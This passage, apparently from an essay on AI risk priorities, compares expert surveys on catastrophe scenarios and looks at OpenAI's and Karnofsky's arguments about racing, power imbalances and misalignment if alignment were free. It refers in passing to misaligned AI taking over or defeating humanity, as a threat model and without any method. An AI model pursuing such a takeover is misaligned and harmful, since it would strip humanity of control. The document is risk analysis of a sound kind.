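On average, respondents rated the five scenarios about equally likely, and they also gave substantial probability to "other scenarios". Individual researchers disagreed a great deal and were unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

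If the five named scenarios were equally likely, war and misuse would make up two-fifths of their total probability. If that total was 10%, free alignment would remove most of the risk from the other three and leave about 4%, or slightly more, because a world that avoided an AI takeover could still have a war.

The survey can't show how much of that 4% is due to racing, since Carlier, Clarke and Schuett didn't ask. They had no separate scenario for a permanent dictatorship, which respondents might have counted as misuse or as something else. The respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, and 60 of the people contacted didn't reply. The question covered only existential catastrophes, so it left out harms such as a decade of high unemployment.

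Later surveys are hard to compare with this one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about the same share said so of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Neither danger requires misalignment. But the respondents were AI researchers in general, and they rated their concern rather than dividing up a probability, so their answers don't show that anyone had changed their mind since 2021.

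The 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes unsafe releases part of its definition of competition, so an expert who feared racing because it could lead to war could not have expressed that fear by rating that risk. To find out how the balance of fears about racing has changed, a survey would have to ask experts to rate racing again on the assumption that alignment costs nothing.

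In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that AGI developers might need to slow down at critical moments to give society time to adapt, even if they didn't need to do so "to solve technical alignment problems". It also warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, as could a misaligned superintelligence. OpenAI had broadened its case for slowing down within five years of its Charter, which had blamed racing only for a shortage of safety precautions.

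Perry World House published papers in 2025 on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more people's hands. Contributors included specialists in international relations and national security, who could be expected to ask about war. Amodei returned to misalignment in his September 2026 essay, partly because of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. People's fears about a race seem to depend a good deal on their profession and on recent events.

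### Karnofsky's case for putting misalignment first

Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board by 2019 and now works at Anthropic. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he writes that people generally overrate concern about power imbalances compared with misaligned AI, but that the concern is "still very important". Like Shulman and Armstrong, he thinks a lead of a few months could make one country far more powerful than the rest. He also lists AI that spreads too widely, and progress too fast for society to adapt to, as separate problems.

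He puts misalignment first for several reasons:

- He thinks it is likely by default, unless developers take specific steps to prevent it.
- If misaligned AI defeats humanity, the other problems no longer matter.
- The danger seems avoidable, and the chances improve as more people understand it.
- People find it more exciting to help the good side win than to prevent an impersonal disaster, so they neglect the disaster.
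- They are also too confident that they know which side is good.

If alignment cost nothing, the first three reasons would disappear. Power imbalances would probably move to the top of the list, since Karnofsky's other firm conviction is that good decision-makers should make the key decisions. The list still would not support racing, because people would still be too confident about which side was good. Karnofsky also fears that urging American officials to compete could lead to a reckless national project and provoke other countries into starting their own. Both could happen even if AI were perfectly obedient.

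Free alignment would also remove Karnofsky's best test of which companies to trust. He suggests putting more trust in companies that are willing to fall behind to reduce everyone's risk from misaligned AI. He compares this to the judgment of Solomon, in which the real mother would rather give up her baby than see it killed. If alignment were free, a company could be careful about misalignment without giving up any of its lead, so its care would not be evidence of its motives. The public would need to look for a different sacrifice, such as a company accepting a court's power to overrule it or giving a rival access to its best model.
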